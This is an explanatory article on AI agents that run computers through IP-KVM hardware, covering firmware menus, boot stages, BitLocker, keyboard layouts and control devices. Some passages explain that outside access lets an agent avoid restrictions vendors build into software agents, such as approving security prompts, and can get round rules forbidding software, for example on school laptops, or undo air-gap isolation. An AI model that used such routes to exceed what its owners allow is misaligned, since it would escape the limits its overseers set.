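# AI agents that operate a computer before its operating system runs: firmware setup, installation and recovery by screen, keyboard and mouse

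## What happens before the operating system starts

A computer-use agent is an AI model that operates a computer much as a person would, by looking at the screen and then typing or clicking. Most such agents work through programs inside the operating system, so they can do nothing until it is running. A hardware-level agent instead sees the computer it operates, called the target, only through captured video. It acts only as a USB keyboard and mouse would, sometimes with control of the power button and of a disk image that appears on the target as a USB drive. Because it needs nothing installed on the target, it can work where no operating system is running, in firmware setup menus, boot menus, installers and recovery screens.

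### The agent and the box in between

Administrators could control a computer remotely before its operating system started long before they had AI agents. An IP-KVM (keyboard, video, mouse) is a small computer that plugs into the target's video output and one of its USB ports and connects both to a network, so that somebody elsewhere can see the screen and type. Ordinary remote-desktop software stops working when the target's operating system does, but an IP-KVM has its own power and network connection and stays reachable. BliKVM, which makes these devices, says they are usually used when an operating system won't boot, a network configuration is broken, or a system is being newly installed. Prices have dropped a lot. Armitage (2026), in *This $42 box gives you remote access even if Windows is dead*, described a Wi-Fi model the size of a matchbox. There are other kinds of control device,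 some of them built into the target, but they all give an agent roughly the same thing, a picture of the screen and a keyboard.

The agent works in a loop. A program requests a screenshot from the control device and passes it, along with the task, to a model that can interpret images. The model chooses an action, such as pressing the down arrow twice or clicking at a given point, and the program passes it to the control device, which sends it to the target as USB input. The program then takes another screenshot, and the model checks the result before choosing the next action. BliKVM recommends this loop to customers who want to connect an AI model to its devices, and lets them choose the model. Because the model sees only still screenshots, it misses any prompt that appears and vanishes between two of them. Many such prompts appear in the first seconds of a PC's start.

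"Hardware-level" is a slightly misleading name for this kind of control. A video cable carries pixels and a USB keyboard sends key presses, and neither offers a way to read the target's memory, so the agent can do only what a person at the keyboard could. This is also true of the firmware, the program on the motherboard that starts the machine. Microsoft's Secure Boot instructions have PC makers lock the firmware at the factory, after which it can be changed only by an update signed with the correct key or by a physically present user in the firmware's menus. An agent behind an IP-KVM presumably counts as a physically present user, since the firmware receives only ordinary key presses. The agent can therefore change any setting the maker put in the menus, which can be enough to do damage, but it can't write its own code into the chip that way. It can also start an operating system, log in,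 and run a program that reads memory or installs a firmware update, if the account has the necessary permissions.

### From the power button to the boot menu

Take an ordinary Windows 11 PC with one disk and nothing wrong with it. It goes through these stages, and a person at the keyboard has something different to work with at each:

| Stage | On the screen | What responds | What a person can do |
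|---|---|---|---|
| Power-on checks | Nothing, then the maker's logo | Nothing, then the keyboard | Press a key for setup or the one-time boot menu |
| Firmware menus (only on request, or after a failure) | Menus of the maker's own design | Keyboard; a mouse on some PCs | Change boot order, Secure Boot, devices; pick a USB drive |
| Boot loader | Often still the logo; a menu if the PC has several systems; a request for a disk key | Keyboard | Choose a system, type the key |
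| Kernel | Logo and spinner, or lines of text on Linux | Little, until the new system's USB drivers load | Hardly anything, short of cutting the power |
| Login | Sign-in screen | Keyboard and mouse | Whatever the account allows; restart into recovery |

The firmware runs first. On current PCs it follows the UEFI standard, published by the UEFI Forum. The older kind was the BIOS, and that name is still used for both, including in many menus. The firmware starts with a self-test and makes the disks, keyboard and display usable. The screen is blank at first. Microsoft's *Boot and UEFI*, which is largely about Windows phones, explains that on those devices the earliest code sets up only the minimum hardware, as fast as possible, and draws nothing. Desktop PCs also start blank, usually for a few seconds, but a server or a PC with newly fitted memory can take minutes. An agent that takes a black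 screen to mean the machine is dead and cuts the power will be wrong fairly often.

When the keyboard starts working during this stage depends on the firmware. UEFI Forum's *Overview* describes a design in which a device does nothing until the firmware connects a driver to it, and the firmware may connect only the devices it needs for that boot. For example, a USB keyboard plugged in late stays inactive unless the USB bus driver detects and connects it, and driver writers decide whether that is worth the extra code. The control device's USB cable should therefore be plugged in before the power comes on. Mouse support is less certain. A PC maker has to support a pointer only if it chose to include one in the firmware's console, so some setup menus work only with the keyboard.

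Around the time the logo appears, the firmware listens for a key, often F2 or Delete for setup and F12 for a one-time boot menu, though makers differ. The wait can be very short. NVIDIA's *Boot Tab*, a manual page for a machine that isn't an ordinary PC, gives a default of one second. Dasharo's *Boot Maintenance Manager*, the guide to one openly documented PC firmware, describes a Fast Boot option that cuts hardware initialization to the minimum, sets the wait to zero and makes the hotkeys useless. Users then have to enter setup through the operating system, with the command `shutdown /r /fw` or the recovery environment on Windows, or an entry in the GRUB boot menu on Linux. Dasharo users can also lock themselves out completely by turning off both USB and the old PS/2 keyboard port, since the firmware doesn't check that a working keyboard remains. Some other firmware presumably has the same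 problem.

If nobody presses a key, the firmware's boot manager chooses what to load using variables stored in a small memory on the motherboard that survives power-off. Each boot entry is a variable with a readable name that points to a file to load, and another variable holds the order. According to *Boot Manager Boot Option Processing* from TianoCore, the open-source project on which much PC firmware is based, the boot manager loads the first entry when its timer runs out, tries the next if that one returns an error, and may show the user a menu when it reaches the end of the list. A PC that opens a firmware menu unprompted, or starts trying to boot from the network, has quite possibly failed to boot from its disk.

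Another variable, BootNext, sets the boot entry for a single start. The firmware deletes BootNext before trying that entry, as TianoCore's *Boot Manager BootNext Processing* describes, so a one-time choice can't trap the machine in a loop. This is the setting to use for starting an installer or a recovery drive once. The UEFI Forum standardised the variables but left the menus to the makers, so an agent has to read each maker's menu to find the setting. Dasharo labels it "Boot Next Value", while Lenovo's *Boot Manager*, for an edge server, has "Select Next One-Time Boot Option".

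### Secure Boot, the TPM and the encrypted disk

With Secure Boot, the firmware checks a boot loader's signature before running it. The firmware keeps one list of signers and file fingerprints that it accepts and another of ones that it refuses, and it refuses anything on both. The check covers the installed system, drivers on add-in cards, and anything started from a USB stick. If Windows Boot Manager fails, the firmware tries a backup copy, and if that fails too, it tries whatever repair the PC maker has provided. When the firmware refuses a file, the screen might show a short message about a security violation, or the PC might just move on to the next boot entry, which is easy to mistake for a bad USB stick.

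Microsoft's Secure Boot certificates from 2011 expired in 2026, with Microsoft giving the dates as 24 June, 27 June and 19 October. According to Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026), a PC that missed the 2023 replacements still starts and takes ordinary updates, but doesn't get new protections for the early boot. Expired certificates are therefore unlikely to be the reason a PC doesn't start.

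The TPM is a security chip, now often part of the processor, that keeps a record of the boot. Before each piece of early software runs, the software already running takes a cryptographic fingerprint of it and adds that to the TPM's registers. Microsoft calls these fingerprints measurements. The TPM doesn't stop software from running, but it can hold a secret and release it only when the record matches the one from when the secret was stored.

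Disk encryption uses this record. BitLocker, the Windows version, encrypts the Windows partition, and on a typical PC the TPM protects the key. When the record matches, the TPM releases the key and Windows starts as usual. When something has changed, such as the firmware version or the Secure Boot setting, the TPM withholds the key and the PC stops at a screen that asks for a 48-digit recovery key. An agent can't get past this screen without that key, however well it navigates menus. The change that caused it may look harmless. Windows Latest's *Windows 11 Secure Boot certificates have expired* (2026) covered a question session in July where administrators complained of PCs stuck in BitLocker recovery. They were told that the certificate update shouldn't cause this and that the usual cause is the device's firmware or its TPM measurements. Linux installations with an encrypted disk more often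 ask for a passphrase at every start, so a passphrase request there doesn't mean something is wrong.

### Boot loader, kernel, login

On a healthy PC, the firmware now hands over to the boot loader. For Windows this is Windows Boot Manager, which is a different program from the firmware's own boot manager. According to Microsoft's *Explore the Windows client startup architecture*, it reads a small database of start-up settings, shows a menu if there is more than one system to choose from, and starts a second program, Winload. Winload loads the kernel (the core of the operating system) and the drivers that the kernel can't do without. If the PC was hibernating, Windows Boot Manager instead starts a program that reads the saved state back from disk. By default, an ordinary shutdown also saves part of the state for the next start, so shutting Windows down and switching it on again isn't quite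 a clean start.

Linux differs mostly in the middle of the start-up sequence. The reference manual for Debian, one of the main Linux distributions, describes four stages: UEFI, the boot loader (usually GRUB), a miniature system that runs entirely in memory, and the normal system. The miniature system finds and unlocks the real disk. Debian's installer runs from a similar system in memory, so it can wipe the disk without erasing the system it is running from. The boot loader's menu may not appear. Under the conventions of systemd, the software that manages start-up on most distributions, a timeout of zero starts the default entry with no menu, but the boot loader should still listen briefly for a key unless somebody has disabled the menu.

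When the boot loader has what it needs, it calls ExitBootServices, which ends the firmware's boot services, including its boot-time drivers. After that, a USB keyboard works only if the operating system has its own driver for it. There is normally a gap of a few seconds during which key presses have no effect.

Microsoft's October 2025 security update for Windows 11 stopped USB keyboards and mice from working in the Windows recovery environment, though they still worked in Windows itself, according to Microsoft's *October 14, 2025—KB5066835* (2025). A later update fixed the problem. Before the fix, a hardware-level agent on an affected PC could have used the firmware's menus and read the recovery screen, but could not have operated it.

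That recovery environment, Windows RE, is a small separate Windows with repair tools, and it is the main alternative to a normal start at this last stage. It starts automatically after several failed starts. Microsoft's *Windows recovery environment* also describes how to force it by switching the PC on, holding down the power button when the logo appears, doing both again, and letting the third start run. An agent can do this only if its control device can operate the power button. Windows RE can also be opened from a recovery drive, or from Windows installation media through the repair option on the installer's opening screens. It offers start-up repair, a command prompt, removal of recent updates, a full reset of the PC and a restart into the firmware settings. Some of the tools need the BitLocker recovery key if the disk is encrypted.

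Windows can also crash once the kernel is running, and the crash screen no longer looks the way most people remember it, or probably the way it appears in much of any model's training data. In 2025 Microsoft changed the screen from blue to black and removed the sad face. The new screen looks much like the one for a Windows update, as Tom's Hardware's *Windows Blue screen of death axed after 40 years* pointed out, although it does list the stop code and the driver at fault. BGR's *Windows 11 Is Finally Killing The Blue Screen Of Death* quotes Microsoft's figure of about two seconds of downtime for most users in an unexpected restart. An agent that looks at the screen every five seconds could miss the crash entirely, or mistake it for an update and wait.

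If none of this happens, the kernel loads the remaining drivers, the screen switches to graphics, and a service called Winlogon shows the sign-in screen. The keyboard and mouse both work from this point. The agent needs a password to sign in, and then it sees the same desktop that a program installed on the PC could operate.

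## What access from outside adds, compared with software on the machine

Before anyone has signed in to a PC, a hardware-level agent often works when a program on the PC cannot. After sign-in, the program can do nearly everything the agent can, and faster. The choice between them depends mostly on the state of the PC and partly on what its owner allows.

A software-level agent, the common kind, works inside the operating system. It may be a desktop app that takes screenshots and moves the pointer, or a coding agent that logs in over SSH, the standard way to get a command line on another machine across a network. A virtual machine is a computer simulated by software on a physical one, the host, which draws its screen and supplies its keyboard. An agent that can use this console can work in the virtual machine's firmware and boot menu without a control device.

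| State of the target | Software-level agent | Virtual machine's console | Hardware-level agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Nothing | Blank screen; the host can start the machine | Blank screen; can start the machine only with power control |
| Firmware setup | Nothing, though it can request setup for the next restart | Sees the virtual firmware's menus and sends keys | Sees the menus and sends keys; mouse on some PCs |
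| Boot menu | Nothing, though it can change the default entry beforehand | Sees the menu and chooses, if the key arrives in time | Same as the console |
| Installer | Nothing, unless somebody set the installer up to accept network logins | Operates it; the host attaches the installation image | Operates it; needs a USB stick or a disk image from the control device |
| Crash screen | Nothing; it stopped with the operating system | Reads the error; the host can reset the machine | Reads the error; can force a restart only with power control |
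| Locked desktop | Ordinary program: nothing. Suitable system service: sees the screen and can sign in | Sees the screen and types the password | Same as the console |
| Open desktop | Screen, windows, files, commands and their output | Screen, keyboard and mouse | Screen, keyboard and mouse |

The last two columns are nearly the same because the model receives a picture and sends keys in both cases. They differ in control of power and disks, which a host has by default and a control device may not have. Many business PCs have built-in remote management, such as Intel AMT, which works below the operating system. Intel's *Remote Access with KVM over IP* advertises control of such PCs even when they are off or unresponsive, though "off" presumably means shut down but still connected to power.

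A virtual machine can often skip the early stages. In *Safe Yolo Mode*, metachris (2026) starts from a ready-made Ubuntu disk image and leaves the setup to cloud-init, a program that configures a new system at its first start. The machine is running within seconds, with no installer screens.

### Can software reach a locked Windows machine?

Makers of control devices tend to place the point where software can take over later than the table does. The open-source program mcp-kvm lets an AI model operate a control device through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to offer tools to models. According to its developers' checklist on the Python package index (PyPI's *mcp-kvm*), software agents can automate a logged-in desktop, but can't log in to a locked Windows machine, fix a blue screen or boot loop, change firmware settings, or work on a machine where nobody can install software.

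The entry for locked Windows machines is wrong as a general statement, because a service with system privileges can operate the sign-in screen. Windows keeps that screen on a separate desktop from the user's programs and switches to it on Ctrl+Alt+Del, as Microsoft's *Initializing Winlogon* describes. A program that the user started normally can't see or click anything there. AskUI sells AgentOS, a program through which agents operate computers. AskUI's *Capabilities* lists working the Windows logon screen and sending Ctrl+Alt+Del as things AgentOS can do when installed as a service. *Service Mode vs. User Mode*, from the automation company UiPath, describes a similar mode for unattended work with the screen locked or nobody logged in.

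Microsoft's *SendSAS function (sas.h)* documents an ordinary function that a service can call to send Ctrl+Alt+Del, if the computer's policy allows it. A program that isn't a service can also call it, but must be signed and sit in a protected folder. AskUI tells customers who might build their own tool that sending Ctrl+Alt+Del takes a signed kernel driver, but it has its own reasons to make this sound hard.

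OpenAI's coding agent Codex became able to use Mac apps behind a locked screen in May 2026, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI's Codex Can Now Use Your Mac Even When It's Locked* (2026). The user has to turn this feature on beforehand. According to OpenAI's *Computer Use*, Codex then installs a plug-in that takes part in unlocking the Mac. It briefly unlocks the Mac during an active task, covers every display, and locks the Mac again if somebody touches the keyboard or mouse. On Windows, Codex at first worked only in the foreground of the active desktop, according to The Tech Outlook's *OpenAI rolls out Windows support for Codex's Computer Use* (2026).

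The remaining difference is in preparation. An administrator must have installed the service before the machine locked, and Windows has to be working well enough to run it. A hardware-level agent needs only a cable and the password. In *MCP Feature*, a guide to connecting an AI model to the NanoKVM Cube, Liang (2026) suggests checking whether the target is waiting for unlocking or login when the agent can't control it. Signing in from outside is simple with the password. A tool for the JetKVM control device, described in Glama's *JetKVM MCP Server*, recognises the macOS lock screen from the video, types the password, and has safety controls against typing it on any other screen.

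Outside access also avoids restrictions that software makers build into their agents. Codex's computer use can't operate terminal apps, authenticate as an administrator or approve security prompts, and OpenAI says automating terminals could bypass its security policies. An agent that types on a USB keyboard can do all of these if it knows the right password. That's useful in a repair, but only the account's permissions then limit what the agent can do on the target.

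The checklist's entries for blue screens and firmware are sound, but "fix" is a stronger claim than the developers support. Their release is an alpha, version 0.1, and they give no results from repaired machines. They call the adapter for PiKVM, a widely used IP-KVM, functional, but say they haven't verified it on real hardware. The default adapter uses no control device and instead moves the pointer on the machine running mcp-kvm. Anyone who installs mcp-kvm with its default settings therefore gets a software-level agent, which can't do the things in the checklist either.

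### What an agent loses by staying outside

AskUI offers both kinds of access, so its documentation is a fairly good guide to what is lost by working from outside. Its Host Mode uses software on the target machine, while its Companion Mode controls the target through USB and captured video. The detailed table in the documentation shows that Companion Mode lacks window management, process control, support for several displays, direct typing of Unicode characters, and the command-line interface, although the company promises in its introduction that both modes have the same capabilities.

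An outside agent also has no accessibility tree, the operating system's list of the buttons, fields and labels on the screen, kept mainly for screen readers. A software-level agent can look up the "Next" button in this tree instead of estimating its position from a picture. The loss is limited because the tree is often imperfect and an agent can work without it. *HIDAgent* (Bigham, 2026) cites surveys that found at least one labelling error on more than 90% of iPhone screens, Android screens and web pages. Bigham's toolkit, built from under $30 of parts, works from pixels alone. Firmware menus have no such tree for any agent to use.

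Losing direct access to files and command output matters more. A program on the target can run a command and get back its text and its exit code, the number that shows whether it succeeded. From outside, the agent types the command, waits, and reads the result off the screen. foss.global's *@push.rocks/smartkvm* works around this by typing each command between two others, one that prints a start marker and one that prints an end marker with the exit code. It then runs text recognition on the screen about every half second until the end marker appears.

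This depends on accurate text recognition. The parser accepts odd spacing but doesn't correct misread characters, so a command can finish and still be reported as timed out because one letter of the marker was wrong. An agent that retries after a timeout could then run the command twice, which is harmless when listing a directory but may not be when resizing a partition. Long output also scrolls off the top of the screen, so it's safer to have the command write its output to a file on the target and then display the last few lines.

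Pasting text through an IP-KVM is slow and error-prone because the device types it one key at a time. JetKVM's *Keyboard & Mouse* warns that if the layout setting doesn't match the target's, pasted text comes out wrong, with z for y on a German computer, for example. JetKVM skips characters that the layout can't type, and a slow computer may drop others. In a password field, nobody can see these mistakes. At the 10-millisecond pause per character in foss.global's example, a 50,000-character file takes over eight minutes. For anything that long, it's better to put the file on a disk image and have the control device present it as a USB drive, a feature called virtual media.

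The agent also can't be sure that an action worked. In Bigham's toolkit, the microcontroller that emulates the keyboard returns "success" for each command, but this means only that it sent the key press. The target may have missed the key press while switching drivers, or a different window may have received it. The agent has only the next screenshot to check, and this can mislead because a menu can display a new value before it has been saved. Some control devices provide a little more information. *Radxa Zero 3W Powers Compact IP-KVM with BIOS OCR* (Mendoza, 2026) describes the USBridge-KVM 2.0, which turns text-mode firmware screens into text that an agent can read directly, and monitors the target's power and disk lights. The device doesn't yet recognise graphical UEFI menus, which many newer PCs have.

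### What current agents gain from code

Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026) measured part of what a command line adds for an agent that can already click. In *OS-Helix*, they trained a 27-billion-parameter model to choose at each step between a screen action and Python or Bash code, with the code's output and error messages returned to the model as text. On 361 tasks on a running Ubuntu desktop, the same trained model completed 62.75% with code execution and 52.13% without it. When it could run code, about 28% of its actions were code.

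That gap probably overstates the value of a shell a bit, because the researchers trained the model to rely on code and then took the code away. Giving a code tool to a model without such training helped much less. The original model scored 46.61% with clicks alone and 46.50% with code added. A sibling model gained three to four points, and an older one lost about two. The trained model also took fewer steps than the original, while adding the code tool without training didn't reduce the number of steps.

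For an agent that has to stay outside, a better model can make up the difference. Kimi K2.6, a much larger model, reached 73% on the same tasks using only the screen. All of these tests began with a working desktop, so they measure the effect of staying outside only once the operating system is running, not in installers or firmware menus. Yang and colleagues also warn that errors can do more harm when an agent uses code. A wrong click usually opens the wrong window, while a wrong command can delete a directory.

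The same model can usually work with both kinds of access. OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide for developers, recommends code for tasks with loops and conditions, and also explains how to let a model use an existing remote-screen or MCP tool. Switching between the two therefore means changing the model's tools, and the model can keep its notes on the job.

### Handing over to a shell

Agents usually work from outside until the target accepts a network login, and then switch to that. DustinTrap's *kvm-pilot* supports both methods in a single MCP server. It uses an IP-KVM for the power-on checks, firmware, boot loader and installation, and SSH once an operating system is running. On servers it can also query the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer that reports the server's state and controls its power. On business laptops it can use Intel AMT, which can show boot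 screens that the video output doesn't carry.

From outside, the agent therefore only has to get an operating system running with the network up, an SSH server on and an account it can use. Many Linux installers offer the SSH server as a checkbox, and ticking it saves a lot of typing later. The agent then reads the machine's network address off the screen and tries to connect. Once connected, it should first run `hostname` and compare the output with the captured screen, because an address copied from a picture may belong to another machine.

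The control device should stay plugged in after that, because a change to the network settings can cut off the shell, and so can an update that leaves the machine unable to start. Autonomic wrote a recovery procedure for such failures after an incident in August 2026 with a server rented from the hosting company Hetzner. If Hetzner reports the server as running but it answers neither SSH nor ping, it has probably started but is broken, so the next step is a screenshot of the console to see what it started. The step after that is a plain restart. If the default boot entry is the broken one, Autonomic advises starting the host's rescue system instead of trying to catch the GRUB menu over a remote screen. The same advice seems sensible for a physical machine whose control device can present a rescue disk.

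### Machines that can't take software

Some machines never reach the hand-over. AskUI's *Control Modes* recommends Companion Mode for kiosks, embedded systems and locked-down environments. TinyPilot, which makes IP-KVMs, names lab equipment, industrial systems and legacy machines as targets in a press release for its automation licence. Bigham also suggests access from outside for people who don't trust the computer in front of them, since the agent and its memory stay on a separate machine.

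"Can't install software" can mean several things. If the system has no way to run an agent, outside access is the only choice. If nobody wants to install one, turning on a login service that the operating system already includes would be enough. If a rule forbids it, a control device gets around the technical barrier but not the rule, and Bigham gives school-issued laptops as a case where people might use one against policy. The device may also need approval or setup on the target. Macs can ask for permission before accepting a new keyboard, and an iPhone needs two accessibility settings changed first.

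Makers also recommend control devices for air-gapped machines, which are deliberately kept off every network. But connecting an IP-KVM removes much of that isolation, because the device is on a network and, if the model runs in the cloud, images of the screen go there too. Attaching a control device by cable to a local computer that runs the model would preserve more of the isolation, and Bigham's toolkit allows this.

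### Choosing

A software-level agent, preferably one with a shell, is the better choice when the operating system is running and the owner will accept a program or a network login. When there is no operating system to log in to, the better choice is the console for a virtual machine and a hardware-level agent for a physical one. A hardware-level agent is also the choice when the owner allows neither a program nor a network login.

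In *Claude Code Off the Laptop*, k4therin2 describes turning a Windows PC into an Ubuntu server, mostly with software. After k4therin2 turned on SSH in Windows, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code shrank the Windows partition and worked out the disk layout. The agent then had to guide the owner through the firmware settings and the USB stick, and took over again once Ubuntu was installed. A hardware-level agent could cover that middle part by presenting the installation image to the PC, selecting it for one boot and going through the installer. Connecting the device would hardly be worth the trouble for a single PC in the same room, but it makes more sense if the PC is in another city or if there are forty of them.

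Suppose an office PC locks every evening, but an old accounting program on it has to export a report each night. Windows is running the whole time, so the lock screen isn't a reason to buy a control device. A service such as AskUI's or UiPath's can sign in, run the export, and check that the file exists and isn't empty. If the PC's supplier forbids added software, a hardware-level agent can type the password and click through the same export. It would see only a message that the export had finished, so the program should save the report to a shared folder, where a script on another machine can check it.

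## Connecting the agent to the machine

Bigham's toolkit is a very simple control device. It captures video and emulates a keyboard and mouse, but has no power control or virtual media. It makes a good first example because the paper explains how each part works.

### A control device made of three parts

Bigham's toolkit, HIDAgent, sits between the target and an ordinary computer that runs the agent. An HDMI-to-USB converter lets that computer read the target's video output. A Raspberry Pi Pico, a $4 microcontroller board, plugs into the target's USB port and acts as the keyboard and mouse. The agent's computer can't do this itself because the USB chips in most computers can't act as a keyboard. The Pico's only USB port goes to the target, so the agent's computer sends it commands over a wired serial link, through a $6 adapter. Bigham decided against Wi-Fi because the Pico and the agent's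 computer would have had to join the same network.

Each command is a short piece of JSON, a text format for structured data. To click, the agent's computer sends `{"type": "click", "x": 121, "y": 2145}`, and the Pico replies `{"result": "success"}`. In early tests the target machines had trouble when commands arrived faster than a person could produce them, so the Pico now pauses for about 0.1 seconds between commands. The toolkit can also log every screenshot with the click's location marked. This feature is worth copying in similar systems because it's the quickest way to tell whether the model made a bad decision or the click was badly aimed.

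Bigham connected two agents to the toolkit. One used Anthropic's Claude in its computer-use mode. The other ran entirely on the agent's computer, where OmniParser located the buttons and text on the screen and Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma model chose the action. Bigham tried both informally on Android, iOS, macOS and Windows, with tasks such as opening a new note with a given title. Both completed some steps, and Claude was substantially better. Android was harder because it has no keyboard shortcut for opening an app by name. Both agents clicked inaccurately on large desktop screens, and lowering the resolution below 1,000 pixels a side didn't help. Telling the agent to consider which system it was looking at prevented some errors, such as trying to open Firefox on an iPhone.

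Bigham gives no success rates, and every trial started with a running operating system. The models date from 2025, and Bigham notes that accuracy on large screens was already improving. The trials are decent evidence that one cheap device works with four operating systems, but we can infer little from them about how well a current agent would perform with it.

### What the target receives from the keyboard

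Before anyone used Bigham's device in a firmware menu, they would need to check that it supports the boot protocol, a fixed data format for USB keyboards and mice. Under the USB standard for these devices, *Device Class Definition for Human Interface Devices (HID) Version 1.11* (2000), an input device normally supplies a table of its keys, buttons and axes, which the operating system's driver uses to interpret its data. Code for reading such tables was too much for the firmware of the time, so the standard also defines the boot protocol. A keyboard has to declare that it supports this protocol. The firmware then asks the keyboard to switch to it, and the operating system switches it back later.

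A control device that doesn't declare a boot keyboard may work in Windows but not in the setup menu. CircuitPython, the version of Python that runs on HIDAgent's Pico, doesn't declare one unless the program enables it. A keyboard and mouse that share one USB interface don't qualify as a boot keyboard either, although the standard otherwise allows that arrangement. Much current firmware can presumably read more than the boot protocol, but relying on that is unwise.

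In the boot protocol, a keyboard sends eight-byte messages. One byte records which of Ctrl, Shift, Alt and the Windows key are down, one is reserved, and the other six list the remaining keys that are down. Each message shows only which keys are down, so typing "ll" takes a message listing l, one with an empty list, and another listing l. The target repeats a key that stays on the list long enough. If the program sends "down arrow pressed" and then stalls before sending the release, the highlight moves several times and lands on the wrong boot entry. The control device should therefore time the release itself instead of waiting for a second message over the network.

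The target keeps track of Caps Lock, Num Lock and Scroll Lock, and also sends the keyboard the state of its lights in one byte. The client in DustinTrap's kvm-pilot can read these lights on PiKVM devices. When the screen is black or frozen, an agent can press Caps Lock, check whether the light changes, and press it again to undo it. A change means that something on the target is still processing keys, though it doesn't show which window they are going to.

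#### Why passwords come out wrong

A key code stands for a position on the keyboard, and the target computer maps it to a character. *Appendix C*, a copy of the USB table of key codes, notes that the Y key on a North American keyboard sends the same code as the Z key on a German one. To type text, a control device has to convert each character to a key position, so the wrong layout setting garbles pasted text. On a German computer, a device set to a US layout swaps y and z, and types a quotation mark for @ and a hyphen for a slash.

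A password field hides the wrong characters that a mismatched keyboard layout produces, so the agent will probably conclude that the password is wrong and retry it until the account locks. The layout may also change while a PC starts, because firmware menus and GRUB often assume a US keyboard even if the operating system later uses another layout.

It's safer to test the keyboard layout before entering a password. The agent can type the password's punctuation marks, a y and a z into a visible field on the same screen, such as the user name field, then read the result and clear it. It shouldn't type the password itself there, because the screenshots would show it. A disk passphrase prompt has no visible field, so the best protection is a passphrase that comes out the same in both layouts. For US and German keyboards, it can use digits and any letters except y and z. French keyboards move more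 letters and need Shift for the digits.

Shortcuts can cause the same trouble. HIDAgent's function for opening applications presses the Windows key and the space bar (Command and space on a Mac). On Windows this combination normally switches between installed keyboard layouts, so on a PC with two layouts, everything the agent types afterwards could be wrong.

### Aiming the pointer

An ordinary mouse is a relative device, so it reports how far it has moved but not where the pointer is. Touchscreens and drawing tablets are absolute devices, which report a position within a fixed range that the target scales to the screen. An absolute pointer suits an agent much better because the agent can convert a point on the screenshot to a device position by simple proportion.

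The boot protocol's mouse report has room only for buttons and relative movement. PiKVM's *Mouse modes* describes absolute positioning as the default, with a relative mode for firmware that doesn't support it. For servers, Lenovo's *Absolute and relative mouse control* recommends absolute positioning for Windows and newer Linux systems, and another Lenovo manual describes a separate mouse mode for UEFI screens and the SUSE Linux installer. An agent that clicks accurately on the desktop may therefore be unable to move the pointer in the setup menu, and should then change the mode or use the arrow keys.

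HIDAgent uses relative movement, so it has to find out where the pointer is and how far it travels per mouse unit. It moves the pointer left and up by 1,000 pixels at a time until it must be in the top left corner, where the operating system stops it. It then moves to (100, 100), takes a screenshot, moves to (200, 100) and takes another. The distance between the pointer's positions in the two screenshots gives the ratio of mouse units to screen pixels.

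One point would be enough for this if nothing else on the screen changed, but on an iPhone the comparison also picked up the moving second hand of the clock icon. Because the pointer moves only sideways between the two screenshots, the program can ignore changes that don't fit that direction. Most operating systems also accelerate the pointer, moving it further when the mouse moves fast, so HIDAgent divides every long movement into steps of 10 pixels.

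A calibration is valid for only one screen resolution, so DustinTrap's kvm-pilot stores each one for a single machine and resolution and doesn't use it at others. Its calibration tool takes 10 to 30 seconds and needs a still screen with a visible pointer. A PC often changes resolution between its firmware, boot loader and desktop, so calibrating at every stage would be tedious, and hardly worthwhile for a firmware menu with a dozen entries.

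### Getting a picture

Video capture delay varies widely with the hardware. While building the first version of TinyPilot, its maker tried a device that sends HDMI over a network but never got the delay below 800 milliseconds. A cheap HDMI-to-USB dongle worked much better. Makers of current devices advertise delays under 100 milliseconds. The difference matters to a person moving a mouse but hardly at all to an agent, which waits far longer for its model to respond.

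An agent is affected more by how quickly the picture returns after the target changes its display mode, which most PCs do several times while starting. A reader commenting on Hackaday's *TinyPilot Provides KVM Over IP With Low Cost And Even Lower Latency* (2020) had tried several capture devices that lost the picture for three to five seconds at each change, and one that disconnected completely. This is one person's experience with hardware from 2020, but a gap that long could hide the whole prompt for entering setup.

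The control device also acts as the target's monitor. It sends the target a description of the resolutions it accepts, called EDID, and some devices let the user choose this description. 1080p is a cautious setting, because DustinTrap found that the video encoder in GL.iNet's GL-RM1PE, an IP-KVM, can hang at higher resolutions until the device is restarted. Restarting cuts off all control for about a minute. On an older firmware version of the same device, screenshots did not work at all. By default, GL.iNet also turns off the programming interface that agents need, and an update can turn it off again, so a person may see the picture in a browser while the agent gets only errors.

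Laptops are the hardest machines to connect, because many don't send their start-up screens to an external port. DustinTrap reports that an IP-KVM on the HDMI port of a Dell Latitude 5411 can't capture the firmware screens, but Intel AMT returned a full 1920×1080 screenshot of them. The AMT method captures graphical screens but not the old text mode. In *No video output before Windows boot*, techypilot (2022) had the same problem with a TinyPilot and Dell Latitudes made since 2018. The screen showed "No Signal" until Windows loaded, which hid the firmware menus and the BitLocker PIN prompt.

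Michael Lynch of TinyPilot told a customer in *tinypilot for laptops* (2021) that some of his own laptops did mirror these screens to an external port, but others didn't, and TinyPilot couldn't force them to. Control devices that connect by USB-C presumably have the same limitation, since they also depend on the laptop's external video output. It makes sense to test one laptop of the exact model before planning to manage a fleet this way.

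### Power and disk images

On a desktop PC, the power button connects to a few pins on the motherboard. A control device connected to those pins through an adapter can simulate a short press, which starts the PC or signals the operating system to shut down, or a press of several seconds, which cuts the power. PiKVM's v3 and v4 kits include the adapter, according to DustinTrap, while GL.iNet sells it separately and BliKVM's bundles vary. In *(Updated) Comet GL-RM1 Enables Remote Control with 2K Video Resolution*, Mendoza (2025) listed GL.iNet's Comet at $69 alone and $80.90 with the adapter.

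Laptops have no such pins. AMT can control the power of some business models, and Sipeed, which makes the NanoKVM devices, offers a "finger robot" that presses the power button. On machines that support it, a Wake-on-LAN network message can switch on a sleeping or powered-off PC, but it can't force off one that has hung.

The disk image for virtual media can be stored on the control device or on another computer. Mendoza describes the USBridge-KVM 2.0, which uses an image on another computer and can redirect the target's changes to a separate layer, leaving the original image intact. In *JetKVM*, Geerling mounted a Debian 12 image on the JetKVM device to replace Windows 11 on a mini PC.

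The boot menu often lists the image under a name the agent doesn't recognize. When kvm-pilot knows what name the target will show, it includes that name in its list of stored images. The agent should also check such a list before asking someone to upload several gigabytes, because the image may already be on the device.

### IP-KVM, BMC, AMT or virtual console

Some targets come with a control device already inside. Most servers have a BMC, which programs reach through Redfish, the current standard, or IPMI, the older one. PCs with Intel's vPro brand have AMT, and a virtual machine has the console of its hypervisor, the program on the host that runs it. These differ a good deal in what they can see and send:

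| Control device | What it sees | What it sends | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| IP-KVM | Pictures of the video output; on some models, power and disk lights | Keys, pointer, disk image; power with wiring | No picture if the target sends no video |
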